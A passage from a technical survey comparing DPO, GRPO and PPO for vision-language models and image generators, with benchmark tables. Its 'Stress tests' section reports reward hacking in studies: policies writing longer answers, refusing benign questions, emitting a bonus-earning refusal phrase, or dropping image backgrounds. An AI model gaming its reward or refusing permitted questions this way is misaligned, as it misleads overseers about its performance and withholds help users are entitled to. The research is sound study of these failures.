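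Offline DPO did better on hallucination, and online DPO did better on open-ended answers. This difference probably comes more from the preference pairs than from whether training was offline or online. GPT-4V built POVID's pairs around hallucinations, while two new responses from the same policy may both be accurate or may share the same mistake. Mixing the two kinds of pairs kept most of the benefits of each.

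The BDHS rows are a better test of timing because both use the same procedure to make rejected responses. Online rewriting clearly improved the MMHALBench-V score, slightly lowered the LLaVABench and recall scores, and left POPE unchanged. These results support online training much less than Lanchantin and colleagues' results on text do. However, only the rejected responses were newly generated, and the chosen ones came from existing data. A policy that trains on its own best responses may benefit more from online training.

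The choice of dataset had a larger effect than the choice between offline and online training. Amirloo and colleagues ran offline DPO with 5,000 pairs from each of three public datasets, and the LLaVABench scores ranged from 72.1 to 83.1. Training on RLHF-V, whose chosen responses are human corrections of a model's mistakes, produced the lowest score on LLaVABench and the highest on MMHALBench-V.

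Some of the tests were unreliable as well. Many of the trained models reached 86% to 88% on POPE and then stopped improving. When Amirloo and colleagues checked 100 answers that POPE had marked wrong, they found that up to 20 of the official answers were incorrect or debatable. The original MMHALBench used a text-only judge, which sometimes treated correct details as hallucinations because its reference answer didn't mention them. The version in the table lets the judge see the image. Small differences on either benchmark, including some in the table, may therefore be weak evidence that one model is better than another.

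### Reward models that label pairs

In Apple's online runs, a larger general model ranked the responses. A trained reward model can do the same job for a direct loss.

Wang, Wang and colleagues used their scalar reward model, Skywork-VL Reward, to construct preference data for MPO, and the trained model's MathVista score rose from 69.2 to 73.5. The gain shows that a learned scorer and a direct loss can work together on visual reasoning, even though reasoning was Skywork-VL Reward's weakest category on VL-RewardBench. The gain alone doesn't show how much the reward model contributed. Preference pairs for maths problems can also be labelled using an answer key, as they were for MMPR.

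When the reward model only labels a fixed set of pairs, the policy can't exploit it during training as it can under GRPO. The labels still contain any scoring errors made before training, and the experiments on image generation suggest that these errors can harm training if the method for choosing pairs favours extreme scores.

### DPO and GRPO for image generation

Comparisons of image generators can hold more of the pipeline fixed. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained Janus-Pro, which generates an image as a sequence of discrete tokens, as a language model generates text. The model assigns each sequence a probability, so the usual DPO and GRPO losses apply directly. The results may not carry over to diffusion models, which don't generate images token by token.

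Both methods used the same 5,600 prompts and the same reward models. For each prompt, GRPO generated four images from the current policy and scored them all. For DPO, the starting model generated four images, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the chosen and rejected images. Total computing time was also similar. With HPS, a reward model of human preferences, DPO took 2.99 hours and GRPO took 2.92 on the same hardware. DPO's time includes generating and scoring the images, so this comparison is fairer than the one for InternVL3.5.

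The prompts came from T2I-CompBench and describe scenes with several objects, specifying their colours, shapes and positions. Tong and colleagues used this benchmark to test performance on familiar kinds of prompt, and GenEval, whose short prompts begin with "a photo of", to test generalisation.

| Reward | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | T2I-CompBench, DPO | GenEval, GRPO | GenEval, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
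| None (before training) | 38.6 | 38.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| HPS | 50.5 | 53.9 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| ImageReward | 49.8 | 55.7 | 79.3 | 77.7 |
| UnifiedReward | 48.0 | 53.9 | 81.0 | 80.0 |
| Fine-tuned outcome reward model | 53.1 | 55.1 | – | – |
| T2I-CompBench's own metrics | 50.0 | 57.8 | 79.4 | 78.9 |

DPO scored higher than GRPO on T2I-CompBench with every reward, by 5.0 points on average. GRPO scored higher on GenEval with every reward that has results for both methods, by about 1.3 points. With HPS or ImageReward as the reward, DPO slightly lowered the model's GenEval score.

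DPO's lead was largest, at 7.8 points, when the reward was the same set of metrics that T2I-CompBench uses for scoring. In this setting, DPO raised the target metrics more in the same computing time, and a flaw in a learned reward model can't explain the gap.

This is the opposite of what Lanchantin and colleagues found for maths in text, where fresh responses helped. One possible reason is that training here was short, so images from the starting model may have stayed representative of the policy's output for most of it. The comparison also doesn't control for how far each policy moved from the starting model. A policy that had moved further could gain more on familiar prompts and lose more on unfamiliar ones, which is DPO's pattern here. Measuring both methods at equal KL divergence would test this explanation.

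GRPO's advantage on GenEval was not uniform. The table averages the four rewards that have GenEval results.

| GenEval category | Before training | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 54.4 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Position | 76.3 | 80.2 | 72.2 |
| Matching colours to objects | 63.5 | 63.9 | 70.1 |

DPO was much better at giving each object the right colour, while GRPO was better at showing the right number of objects in the right places. DPO would be the better choice for a developer who needs accurate colours, even though GRPO did slightly better overall.

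### How the reward and the data affect the comparison

Tong and colleagues also tested each reward model directly on GenEval's prompts. The untrained policy generated four images for each prompt, and they kept the one the reward model scored highest.

| Reward model | Best of four, no training | After GRPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 82.1 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| ImageReward | 82.4 | 79.3 | 77.7 |
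| UnifiedReward | 84.5 | 81.0 | 80.0 |

The reward models rank in the same order in every column. This suggests that a reward model that is more accurate on unfamiliar prompts also produces a policy that generalises better, with either loss. But there are only three reward models, and HPS and ImageReward are almost tied, so the safest conclusion is that UnifiedReward was the best in all three tests. The choice of reward model changed GenEval scores by up to 2.7 points with DPO and 1.8 with GRPO.

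Choosing the best of four images also beat both kinds of training on GenEval. This requires generating and scoring four images for each one delivered, but it applies the reward model directly to the new prompts, whereas a trained policy has to generalize from what it learned on T2I-CompBench.

The results of the comparison depended on the amount of training data. Tong and colleagues had GPT-4o write more prompts in the style of T2I-CompBench and repeated the HPS runs.

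| Training prompts | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | T2I-CompBench, DPO | GenEval, GRPO | GenEval, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 50.5 | 53.9 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Twice as many | 50.7 | 54.1 | 80.3 | 78.9 |
| Three times as many | 51.1 | 54.3 | 78.2 | 79.3 |

With three times as many prompts, DPO scored higher than GRPO on both benchmarks. Tong and colleagues attribute GRPO's decline to overfitting and DPO's improvement to a more varied set of preferences. The GenEval differences are one or two points and have no reported margins of error, so both GRPO's original lead and its reversal could be partly noise. DPO's advantage on familiar prompts is better supported, because it appears with every reward and every amount of data.

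Generating eight images per prompt instead of four raised DPO's T2I-CompBench score from 53.9 to 55.2. With 16 images, the score fell to 52.9, and DPO's GenEval score fell to 75.3, nearly three points below the untrained model. GRPO's T2I-CompBench score kept rising, reaching 52.0 with 16 images, while its GenEval score ended at 78.5, slightly above where it had started.

Gao and colleagues' work on best-of-n sampling offers an explanation. The highest-scoring of 16 images is more likely than the highest-scoring of four to rank first because of a scoring error, and the lowest is more likely to have been scored too low. DPO trains only on those two images, whereas GRPO uses all 16, which reduces the effect of any one error. Pairing images from less extreme positions in the ranking might let DPO benefit from larger samples.

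Repeated rounds of training had milder effects. After each round, Tong and colleagues generated new images from the updated policy, scored them and replaced the reference model. DPO's T2I-CompBench score rose to 55.3 after three rounds, while its GenEval score reached 78.2 after two and fell to 77.5 after the third. GRPO's GenEval score fell from 79.4 after one round to 78.2 after three, reducing its lead over DPO to less than a point. Most of DPO's extra gain on familiar prompts came in the first round, so the later rounds are hard to justify when each takes about as much compute as the original training.

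## Stress tests: exploited rewards and ignored images

In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained LLaVA-RLHF, which they describe as the first vision-language model fine-tuned with RLHF. Their reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations, and during PPO the policy raised its score by writing longer answers rather than more accurate ones. Researchers have since provoked such failures by training policies on deliberately flawed rewards or by removing the images.

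### A reward model that missed hallucinations

LLaVA-RLHF used 10,000 human comparisons, collected for about $3,000. Crowdworkers compared pairs of responses from an SFT model and chose the one with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if they tied. The reward model also started from an SFT model, so it probably shared some of the policy's mistakes and couldn't correct those.

The remedy, Fact-RLHF, makes three changes. The reward model receives extra facts alongside the image, both in training and when scoring responses. These are usually five captions from the COCO image dataset. A rule subtracts reward for wrong answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions. Another penalty grows with the length of the response.

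| Training of the 7B policy | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| RLHF | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 |
| RLHF | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| Fact-RLHF | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

LLaVA-Bench tests open-ended answers, MMHal-Bench tests for hallucinations, and MMBench has multiple-choice questions. Higher scores are better on all three. The larger reward model added 5.6 points on LLaVA-Bench but nothing on MMHal-Bench, so a team that tested only open-ended answers would have missed the lack of improvement on hallucinations. Fact-RLHF did improve the MMHal-Bench score.

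Sun and colleagues didn't test the three changes separately, so it is unclear which of them helped. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, and they warn that short or evasive answers can score well on it, so the length penalty may account for some of the gain. Captions cover only what their writers mentioned. If none of an image's five captions mentions a dog, that is good evidence against an answer that describes one, but the same captions may not help the reward model judge an answer about a bicycle's gears. The method also needs images that already have captions.

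### Rewards with known flaws

The flaws in LLaVA-RLHF's reward model were accidental, but Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately built flaws into the reward in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, mainly on benign, risky or ambiguous questions about images. The policy should answer benign questions and refuse risky ones. The reward function has access to each question's category, but the policy has to infer it.

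Their outcome-only reward looks at little more than whether the policy refused.

| Question | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

Suppose the policy assigns probability $p$ to a question being risky and $1-p$ to it being benign. Refusing then has an expected reward of $3p - 1.5(1-p)$ and answering has the negative of that, so refusing is better whenever $p$ is above one third. In the clean training set, which has no ambiguous questions, 234 of the 649 questions (36%) were risky. A policy that couldn't tell risky questions from benign ones would therefore get the highest average reward by refusing everything.

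A smaller term in the reward may have done as much damage. It subtracts 0.01 per word and adds 0.1 to responses of more than five words. A six-word answer to a benign question earns 1.54 and a 100-word answer earns 0.60, whether or not either is correct. If all eight sampled responses answer the question, their scores differ almost entirely because of length, and GRPO magnifies such small gaps.

The answer-aware reward gives less weight to whether the response refuses or answers, and adds $3\sqrt{c}$, where $c$ is the share of the words in a reference answer that also appear in the response. A needless refusal or a six-word reply usually misses most of those words. The evidence-aware reward also adds credit for naming things from a list of what the image shows, and subtracts reward for words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

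Qwen3-VL-235B, a larger model from the same family, judged the results. It received the image, question, category and reference answer, and labelled each response as reward hacking or not, using criteria that covered needless refusals and generic answers. In a separate comparison, it scored responses from before and after reinforcement learning on a scale of 0 to 10. These are the results on clean data.

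| | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking rate, outcome-only reward | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Hacking rate, answer-aware reward | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Hacking rate, evidence-aware reward | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Average change in score, answer-aware reward | +0.21 | +0.48 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| Responses that got worse, answer-aware reward | 40.0% | 35.3% | 41.7% | 26.4% |

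Larger models hacked less, but increasing size beyond 8 billion parameters helped little. The 32B model with the outcome-only reward still hacked more often than the 4B model with the answer-aware one. The 32B model's average score fell by 0.64 points, compared with 0.98 for the 2B model, and 54.9% of its responses were worse than before reinforcement learning. That is three times its hacking rate, so many responses got worse without meeting the judge's definition of hacking. This could reflect answers that became shorter and less useful, though Yao and colleagues put more emphasis on over-refusal.

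The share of worse responses is hard to interpret by itself because it counts any drop, however small, and two samples from an unchanged model would also differ in quality. Comparing two sets of responses from the SFT model would have given a baseline. The judge's prompt also identifies which response came from the trained model, and this could influence the scores.

Yao and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning created new failures rather than just preserving old ones. They compute the hacking rate among only the responses that the training reward scored above the SFT model's response to the same question, and in several settings it was higher than the overall rate. This links gains in reward to hacking, but the measure doesn't show whether the SFT response had the same fault. The fall in average scores under the outcome-only reward is better evidence that training did harm.

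Adding ambiguous questions to the training and test sets made hacking more common. With the outcome-only reward, the 2B model's rate rose to 48.1%. Under that reward, refusing an ambiguous question always earns 1.5 points more than answering it, so the reward encouraged this behaviour. But the 32B model's rate also rose, from 11.9% to 15.8%, with the answer-aware reward, which slightly favours answering ambiguous questions. Bad incentives therefore probably don't explain the whole increase, and some of these questions may simply be harder.

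### Checking words or checking the image

The evidence-aware reward uses more information than the answer-aware one, yet policies trained with it hacked more often at every model size. The differences of 2.2 to 3.4 points are consistent but small for a test of 320 questions. With ambiguous questions included, the gap for the 2B model was 6.1 points.

Matching words is a poor way to check a response against an image. In the bicycle example, a needless refusal could earn evidence credit by mentioning a bicycle, a wall and a basket. An accurate description could lose reward for saying "bike" if the list and the reference answer both say "bicycle". LLaVA-RLHF also used text, in the form of captions, to represent the image when computing the reward, but a language model read the captions and could compare meanings.

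For questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the word matching with Qwen3-VL-235B's judgment of whether the image supported the response. This time, adding visual evidence lowered the hacking rate, from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only when the verifier is reliable. However, the task also changed, from safety questions to charts, although they say they changed only the verifier. Qwen3-VL-235B also judged responses in both training and evaluation, so the policy may partly have learned to produce what that model scores highly. The conclusion is plausible, but testing it requires a run on the safety questions, with a different model or people judging the results.

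### Which algorithm exploits a bad reward fastest

Yao and colleagues compared algorithms using a reward with an obvious exploit. One exact refusal phrase earned +5, other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned +1, and everything else earned −1, with a further penalty for long responses. They trained models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO, RLOO, and DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a different loss and clipping rule.

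GRPO's hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53%, and RLOO's between 67% and 68%. DAPO's fell from 67.2% at 2B to 48.5% at 4B and 45.5% at 8B, the lowest of all. Yao and colleagues suggest that larger models can keep their responses varied under DAPO's clipping, but they didn't test this.

The difference between GRPO and RLOO is easier to explain, because only GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose one of eight responses is a refusal containing the exact phrase and the other seven earn −1. RLOO compares each response with the average of the others, which gives the refusal an advantage of 6. GRPO gives it an advantage of about 2.6, so RLOO pushes the policy towards the phrase more than twice as hard.

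GRPO may only have learned more slowly. All three algorithms trained for two passes through the data, and at 2B, RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest. The policy that maximises this reward refuses everything, so any algorithm that optimises less will look more robust. Comparing the policies at equal reward would show whether GRPO resists the exploit or just takes longer to find it. The advice to prefer GRPO when a reward is doubtful still makes some sense, since a slower failure leaves more time to notice it.

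These rewards used fixed rules or, in one case, a judge model. None was learned from human preferences, so the hacking rates don't show how often a policy would exploit a trained reward model. The experiments also didn't test a direct preference loss. A policy trained with DPO on pairs labelled by the outcome-only reward would presumably also have learned to refuse ambiguous questions, although DPO would not have used the size of the +5 bonus.

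### Learning the preference without the image

A direct loss can fail even though there is no reward model to exploit. mDPO (2024) was designed to address one such failure, in which the policy learns to prefer the chosen responses but makes little use of the image. Li, Wang and colleagues explain in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) that ordinary DPO often lets a vision-language model overfit to biases in the text. In the bicycle example, a policy can lower its DPO loss without using the photo by making "dog" less likely after any mention of a basket.

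The answer is to build pairs from images as well as responses. The chosen response $y_w$ stays the same, and the loss compares how much likelier training has made it with the right image $m_w$ and with a wrong one $m_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(m_w, y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(m_l, y_w)\big)$$

If training raises the log-probability of the accurate description by 5 whichever image the policy sees, the DPO loss may fall a lot, but the image loss stays at its starting value of 0.69. The policy can lower the image loss only by responding differently to the two images, for example by making "empty basket" more likely for the original photo than for one with a dog in the basket.

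Because the images differ, this loss doesn't follow from the RLHF objective, though it can still be a useful training signal. Like the DPO loss, it allows the description to become less likely with both images. mDPO adds a term that anchors the reward.

Much then depends on the wrong image. mDPO makes one by cropping the original or adding noise to it. Li and colleagues object that a single wrong image teaches a single distinction. If the wrong photo shows a red bicycle and the right one a blue bicycle, the policy only has to check the colour. Their method, MISP-DPO, uses three wrong images per pair, chosen from COCO to differ from the original in separate ways, and trains the policy to rank the right image above all of them:

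$$-\log \frac{e^{\beta h_w}}{e^{\beta h_w} + \sum_{i=1}^{3} e^{\beta h_i}}$$

Here $h_w$ is the log-ratio of the response with the right image, and $h_i$ is the log-ratio of the same response with wrong image $i$. The full loss also includes ordinary DPO on the text pairs. Li and colleagues trained three models on RLHF-V. Each cell gives the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, where lower is better, followed by accuracy on HallusionBench, another hallucination test.

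| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% / 47.7% | 18.1% / 70.5% | 22.3% / 64.7% |
| DPO | 37.5% / 55.6% | 11.5% / 69.9% | 18.8% / 65.2% |
| mDPO | 49.8% / 47.3% | 14.9% / 67.4% | 21.3% / 62.9% |
| DPO and three random images | 36.5% / 55.9% | 16.7% / 70.2% | 16.7% / 65.0% |
| MISP-DPO | 32.3% / 57.5% | 11.5% / 71.2% | 13.5% / 65.5% |

Surprisingly, mDPO did worse than plain DPO on every model. The comparison may be unfair, because Li and colleagues tried several values of β for their own method and chose 0.5, but kept mDPO's original settings, including a β of 0.1.

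The run with random images is a better test of the image loss itself. Adding the loss to DPO in this run hardly changed LLaVA, made Qwen2.5-VL-7B hallucinate more and made the 3B model hallucinate less. Carefully chosen images did better, but the 3B model's improvement over DPO on a 96-question benchmark, from 18.8% to 13.5%, is a difference of only five answers. IRIS provides stronger evidence for comparing images, since removing a similar term there more than doubled the hallucination rate.

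### Pairs that are too easy

Direct losses can also reduce a model's general ability. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) attribute this to pairs in which the rejected response is obviously wrong. The rejected responses in their main dataset of 180,000 pairs come from weakening the image's influence on a model or from having a language model insert errors, and many of these responses are easy to spot.

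DA-DPO uses two existing models to estimate how easy each preference pair is. It compares the chosen and rejected responses by how well they match the image according to CLIP and by how likely they are under LLaVA-1.5. The method combines the two differences into a number between 0 and 1, adds 1, and multiplies the base β of 0.2 by the result, so β ranges from 0.2 for the hardest pairs to 0.4 for the easiest.

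| Model and training | Hallucination rate, Object HalBench | SeedBench | GQA | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 54.7% | 66.1 | 62.0 | 63.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 43.3% | 57.8 | 45.3 | 70.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DA-DPO | 39.7% | 64.8 | 59.8 | 75.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, none | 41.3% | 75.8 | 59.6 | 80.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, DPO | 34.3% | 73.7 | 55.0 | 72.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, DA-DPO | 28.0% | 75.6 | 59.2 | 73.7 |

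SeedBench and GQA test general understanding of images. DPO reduced hallucination in both models but lowered their scores on these two tests, and DA-DPO recovered most of the drop. LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores fell sharply with DPO, especially on GQA, but the dataset's creators released that DPO model, and it may differ from the DA-DPO model in other ways. The LLaVA-OneVision comparison is better controlled, and its drops are smaller. Qiu and colleagues also list a hallucination rate of 35.7% for mDPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B, lower than for either DPO or DA-DPO, but they mark it as not directly comparable.

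It is less certain that easy pairs are to blame. Qiu and colleagues sorted held-out pairs by difficulty and found that the implicit reward rose more on the easiest quarter than on the hardest. They call this overfitting, but easy pairs should also separate sooner in training without overfitting. If easy pairs are to blame, removing them should help. Dropping 10% to 50% of them raised the GQA score from 45.3 to between 53 and 56, but lowered the SeedBench score from 57.7 to between 50 and 52.

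Training on one quarter of the data at a time, grouped by difficulty, gave another mixed result. When CLIP was used to measure difficulty, training on the hardest quarter led to a hallucination rate of 41.3% on Object HalBench, compared with 52.7% for the easiest. When LLaVA-1.5 was used, the rates were almost the same, at 46.7% for the hardest quarter and 46.3% for the easiest.

Like MM-DPO, the method raises β for clear-cut pairs, so the easiest pairs start with larger updates, here up to twice as large as those for the hardest. Their updates become smaller than those for the hardest pairs only once the gap between the two log-ratios passes about 4.4. MM-DPO raises β to give clear-cut pairs more influence, while this method does so to give them less. The change has the first effect early in training and the second effect later.

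The problem occurs with human comparisons as well as synthetic pairs. On LLaVA-RLHF's human comparisons, plain DPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 54.7% to 58.3%, while DA-DPO lowered it to 48.0%. The reward model that PPO exploited was trained on the same comparisons, so neither PPO nor plain DPO trained the model to avoid hallucinations with this data alone.

### Reinforcement learning on blank images

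Replacing the learned scorer with a verifiable reward doesn't force a policy to use the image either. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on 2,100 geometry problems and rewarded correct final answers. In some runs they replaced every diagram with a blank image or a diagram from another problem. In others they kept the diagram and removed the question and its conditions from the text. They then tested the models on four maths benchmarks with the normal images and text.

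| Training | 3B model, average | 7B model, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 50.9 |
| GRPO, normal data | 44.7 | 53.5 |
| GRPO, blank images | 42.3 | 53.2 |
| GRPO, mismatched images | 42.5 | 54.2 |
| GRPO, question text removed | 42.3 | 53.5 |

The 3B model kept half of its improvement when trained on blank images, and the 7B model kept most of its own. Training on blank images also improved results with two other datasets. The 7B model had its best average when trained on mismatched images, but the lead was 0.7 points and may be noise, since no margins of error are given.

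Some problems can be solved or guessed from the text alone. The 7B model's accuracy on the geometry problems with blank images rose from 9.7% to 14.1% with training. Under GRPO, a rare correct solution gets a large advantage, even if it describes a diagram that the model never received.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mainly strengthens the language model's reasoning. Their results support this, since ordinary GRPO raised the 7B model's accuracy by 5.0 points on questions that state most of the information in text but by only 1.7 points on questions that rely mostly on the image. Part of the gain may come from learning the answer format, which rewards of this type usually check too and which a model can learn without an image. A run that rewarded only the format would show how much this contributes.

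The trained policies still depend heavily on images when they answer. With blank images at test time, the average score of the normally trained 7B model fell from 53.5 to 30.7, and that of the model trained on blank images fell from 53.2 to 31.5. Both models had learned to use images before reinforcement learning began, so a rising score on visual maths is weak evidence that a policy's visual perception has improved.

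### Image generators that drop the background

In image generation, reward hacking is often visible. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) used PPO to train two versions of Stable Diffusion. When the only reward was GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects are present and correctly arranged, the models drew the right objects but simplified or omitted the background. With rewards learned from human preferences, the images instead converged on the styles and colours that the reward model scored highly.

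A KL penalty slowed reward hacking but did not prevent it. At similar reward levels, runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding on text that the penalty acts much like early stopping.

Adding a second reward worked better. Suppose an image with a plain background scores 1.00 on GenEval and 0.20 on HPS, the human-preference reward, while one with a full scene scores 0.95 and 0.35. The plain image scores higher on GenEval alone, but the full scene has the higher total. Liang and colleagues gave the value model a separate output for each reward because the rewards have different scales. With a single shared output, the older of the two models scored 0.42 on GenEval instead of 0.50.

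When the newer model trained on GenEval, HPS and a CLIP reward together, it scored lower on both GenEval (0.92, compared with 0.98 when GenEval was the only reward) and HPS (0.31 instead of 0.36). The only evidence that the images improved is a set of side-by-side examples, with no human ratings or independent measure of quality. Liang and colleagues also report that the shortcuts came back if training went on long enough, so they still recommend stopping early.

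A second reward can only correct faults that it doesn't share with the first. If both overrate saturated colours, adding them strengthens the incentive to produce such colours. Yao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hong and colleagues in which rewards for aesthetics and for matching the prompt were each exploitable, and combining rewards solved only part of the problem.

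## What developers of released multimodal models report doing

Developers of open multimodal models usually publish a technical report with each release. These reports describe the methods the developers chose, but rarely show how an alternative would have performed. The table covers five models with 7 to 38 billion parameters, from four developers. All five were trained with online reinforcement learning, and two were also trained with a direct preference loss.

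| Model | Direct loss | Learned preference reward | Verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork R1V2 | MPO | labels for MPO, then part of the GRPO reward | part of the GRPO reward |
| MiMo-VL | none described | open-ended questions | maths, science, locating objects, counting, finding moments in videos |
| Skywork-R1V3 | none described | filters SFT data only | school maths |
| Keye-VL 1.5 | MPO | labels for MPO, then open-ended questions | maths, science, puzzles, code, charts, locating objects, counting |
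| STEP3-VL-10B | none described | open-ended questions | maths, science, puzzles, charts, locating objects |

### Two Skywork models with different recipes

Chris, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork R1V2*, connected an existing image encoder to QwQ-32B, a text model that could already reason at length. They skipped SFT because earlier work suggested that it can harm later reinforcement learning. They trained the model with MPO, using preference signals from their own reward model, Skywork-VL Reward, and then with GRPO. In the GRPO stage, each response earned the sum of three rewards:

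$$r = r_{\text{rule}} + r_{\text{learned}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

The rule checks the answer, and the format reward checks the response's layout. The learned reward, which again comes from Skywork-VL Reward, is meant to reduce the "alignment tax", the loss of existing abilities that this kind of training can cause.

Chris and colleagues found that the share of samples with non-zero advantages fell from about 60% to under 40% during training. This is unexpected because the learned score can differ even between equally correct responses, so groups in which every advantage is zero should be rare. They may have rounded the learned score or used it on only some questions. To counter the drop, they stored samples with non-zero advantages and reused them, which kept the share above 60% but raised the MMMU score only from 73.4 to 73.6.

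| Test | After SFT | After MPO | After MPO and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 71.6 | 73.2 | 73.6 |
| MathVista | 72.5 | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 54.6 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0 | 79.0 | 78.9 |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 12.1% | 8.7% | 9.1% |

OlympiadBench has competition problems in maths and science, and AIME is a text-only maths competition. MPO accounts for most of the improvement over SFT on every test. GRPO added two points on OlympiadBench, changed the other scores by half a point or less, and slightly raised the hallucination rate. The paper's text gives the SFT model's hallucination rate as 18.4%, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. None of these runs used GRPO without the learned reward, so they don't show whether that reward protected the model's general abilities.

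For Skywork-R1V3, the team dropped both MPO and the learned part of the reward used in R1V2. According to *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025), they started from an InternVL model and brought back SFT, using about 12,000 solutions generated by R1V2. They used Skywork-VL Reward and GPT-4o only to help filter out rambling solutions. They then ran GRPO on 15,000 school maths questions, with a reward of 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.2 for the right format.

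Training on maths alone skewed the model's knowledge. The team corrected this with a final round of supervised training on 10,000 examples from 20 subjects, instead of a learned reward. They updated only the connector, the small network that passes image features to the language model. This raised the MMMU score from 74.5 to 76.0, whereas updating the whole model lowered it to 69.7.

The team also compared GRPO with SFT on maths data, starting from the same model. GRPO raised MathVista from 71.3 to 77.2 and MMMU from 68.1 to 74.5. SFT raised MathVista to 75.9 but lowered MMMU to 65.4. This is good evidence that GRPO generalised better than SFT here, but the comparison did not include a direct preference loss.

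R1V3's final MMMU score is 2.4 points above R1V2's. The gain can't be attributed to dropping MPO, because the starting model, data and reward also changed. The InternVL developers also use MPO, so R1V3's starting model may already have been trained with a direct preference loss.

### How MiMo-VL sends each task to its own scorer

Xiaomi trained MiMo-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, on all its tasks in a single reinforcement-learning run. *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a router that identifies the type of each question and picks the matching scorer.

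| Task | How the scorer sets the reward |
|---|---|
| Maths and science problems | a rule compares the answer with the known one |
| Locating an object with a box | overlap with the correct box |
| Locating an object with a point | whether the point falls inside the correct box |
| Counting | comparison with the true count |
| Finding a moment in a video | overlap with the correct time span |
| Open-ended question, text only | reward model built on MiMo-7B, a text model |
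| Open-ended question with an image | reward model built on MiMo-VL-7B |

If a prompt included a photo of bicycles and asked how many there were, the counting rule would score the response. If it asked for a box around one of them, the overlap measure would score the response, and if it asked for a description, the multimodal reward model would.

The measure for boxes is generalised intersection over union (GIoU). For a predicted box $A$ and a correct box $B$, with $C$ the smallest box that contains both, it is

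$$\text{GIoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} - \frac{|C| - |A \cup B|}{|C|}$$

If the predicted and true boxes are both 100 pixels square and the prediction is 50 pixels too far to the right, the GIoU is 0.33. At 200 pixels the boxes no longer touch and the GIoU is −0.33, and at 400 pixels it is −0.60. Plain overlap would be zero at both 200 and 400 pixels, but GIoU still gives the policy a higher reward for the closer prediction. Xiaomi rescales all rewards to between 0 and 1.

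Each response gets its reward from one scorer, so a high learned score can't make up for a wrong answer to a maths problem, as it could with R1V2's summed reward. Differences between the scorers' scales also matter little, because GRPO compares the rewards of responses to the same prompt and divides by their spread. The balance between tasks therefore depends largely on how many prompts of each kind the training set contains.

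Xiaomi calls the open-ended part RLHF, but a vision-language model rather than people ranked the responses used to train the two reward models. To limit reward hacking, Xiaomi trained the reward models and the policy on the same questions. The policy's responses can still become unlike the ones the reward models were trained on.

Xiaomi's version of GRPO makes only one update per batch of responses and has no KL penalty. On text problems, ordinary GRPO learned faster at first but levelled off after about 20,000 samples, while the one-update version kept improving. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no such drawback when they trained with online DPO on responses from a slightly older version of the model. Direct preference losses may be less sensitive to outdated responses, or their runs may have been too short to show the difference.

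Reinforcement learning raised scores most on tests that resemble the rewarded tasks.

| Test | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Charades-STA (finding moments in videos) | 38.5 | 50.0 |
| VibeEval (open-ended, marked by GPT-4o) | 47.2 | 54.7 |
| RefCOCO (locating objects) | 85.7 | 89.6 |
| CountBench (counting) | 87.0 | 90.4 |
| MathVision | 57.9 | 60.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 59.4 | 59.4 |
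| Video-MMMU (learning from videos) | 53.1 | 43.3 |

The improvement on VibeEval suggests that the learned rewards helped with open-ended questions, although GPT-4o may share some preferences with the model that ranked the training responses. The ten-point fall on Video-MMMU shows that a model trained with a broad set of rewards can still get worse at some tasks.

The tasks also interfered with one another, and mixed training had difficulty matching the results of training on each task alone. Reasoning problems pushed the policy towards longer responses, while counting and locating objects pushed it towards shorter ones. Xiaomi suggests this conflict as a likely cause, along with differences in task difficulty and possible reward hacking. Routing can't prevent such conflicts, because every reward still updates the same weights.

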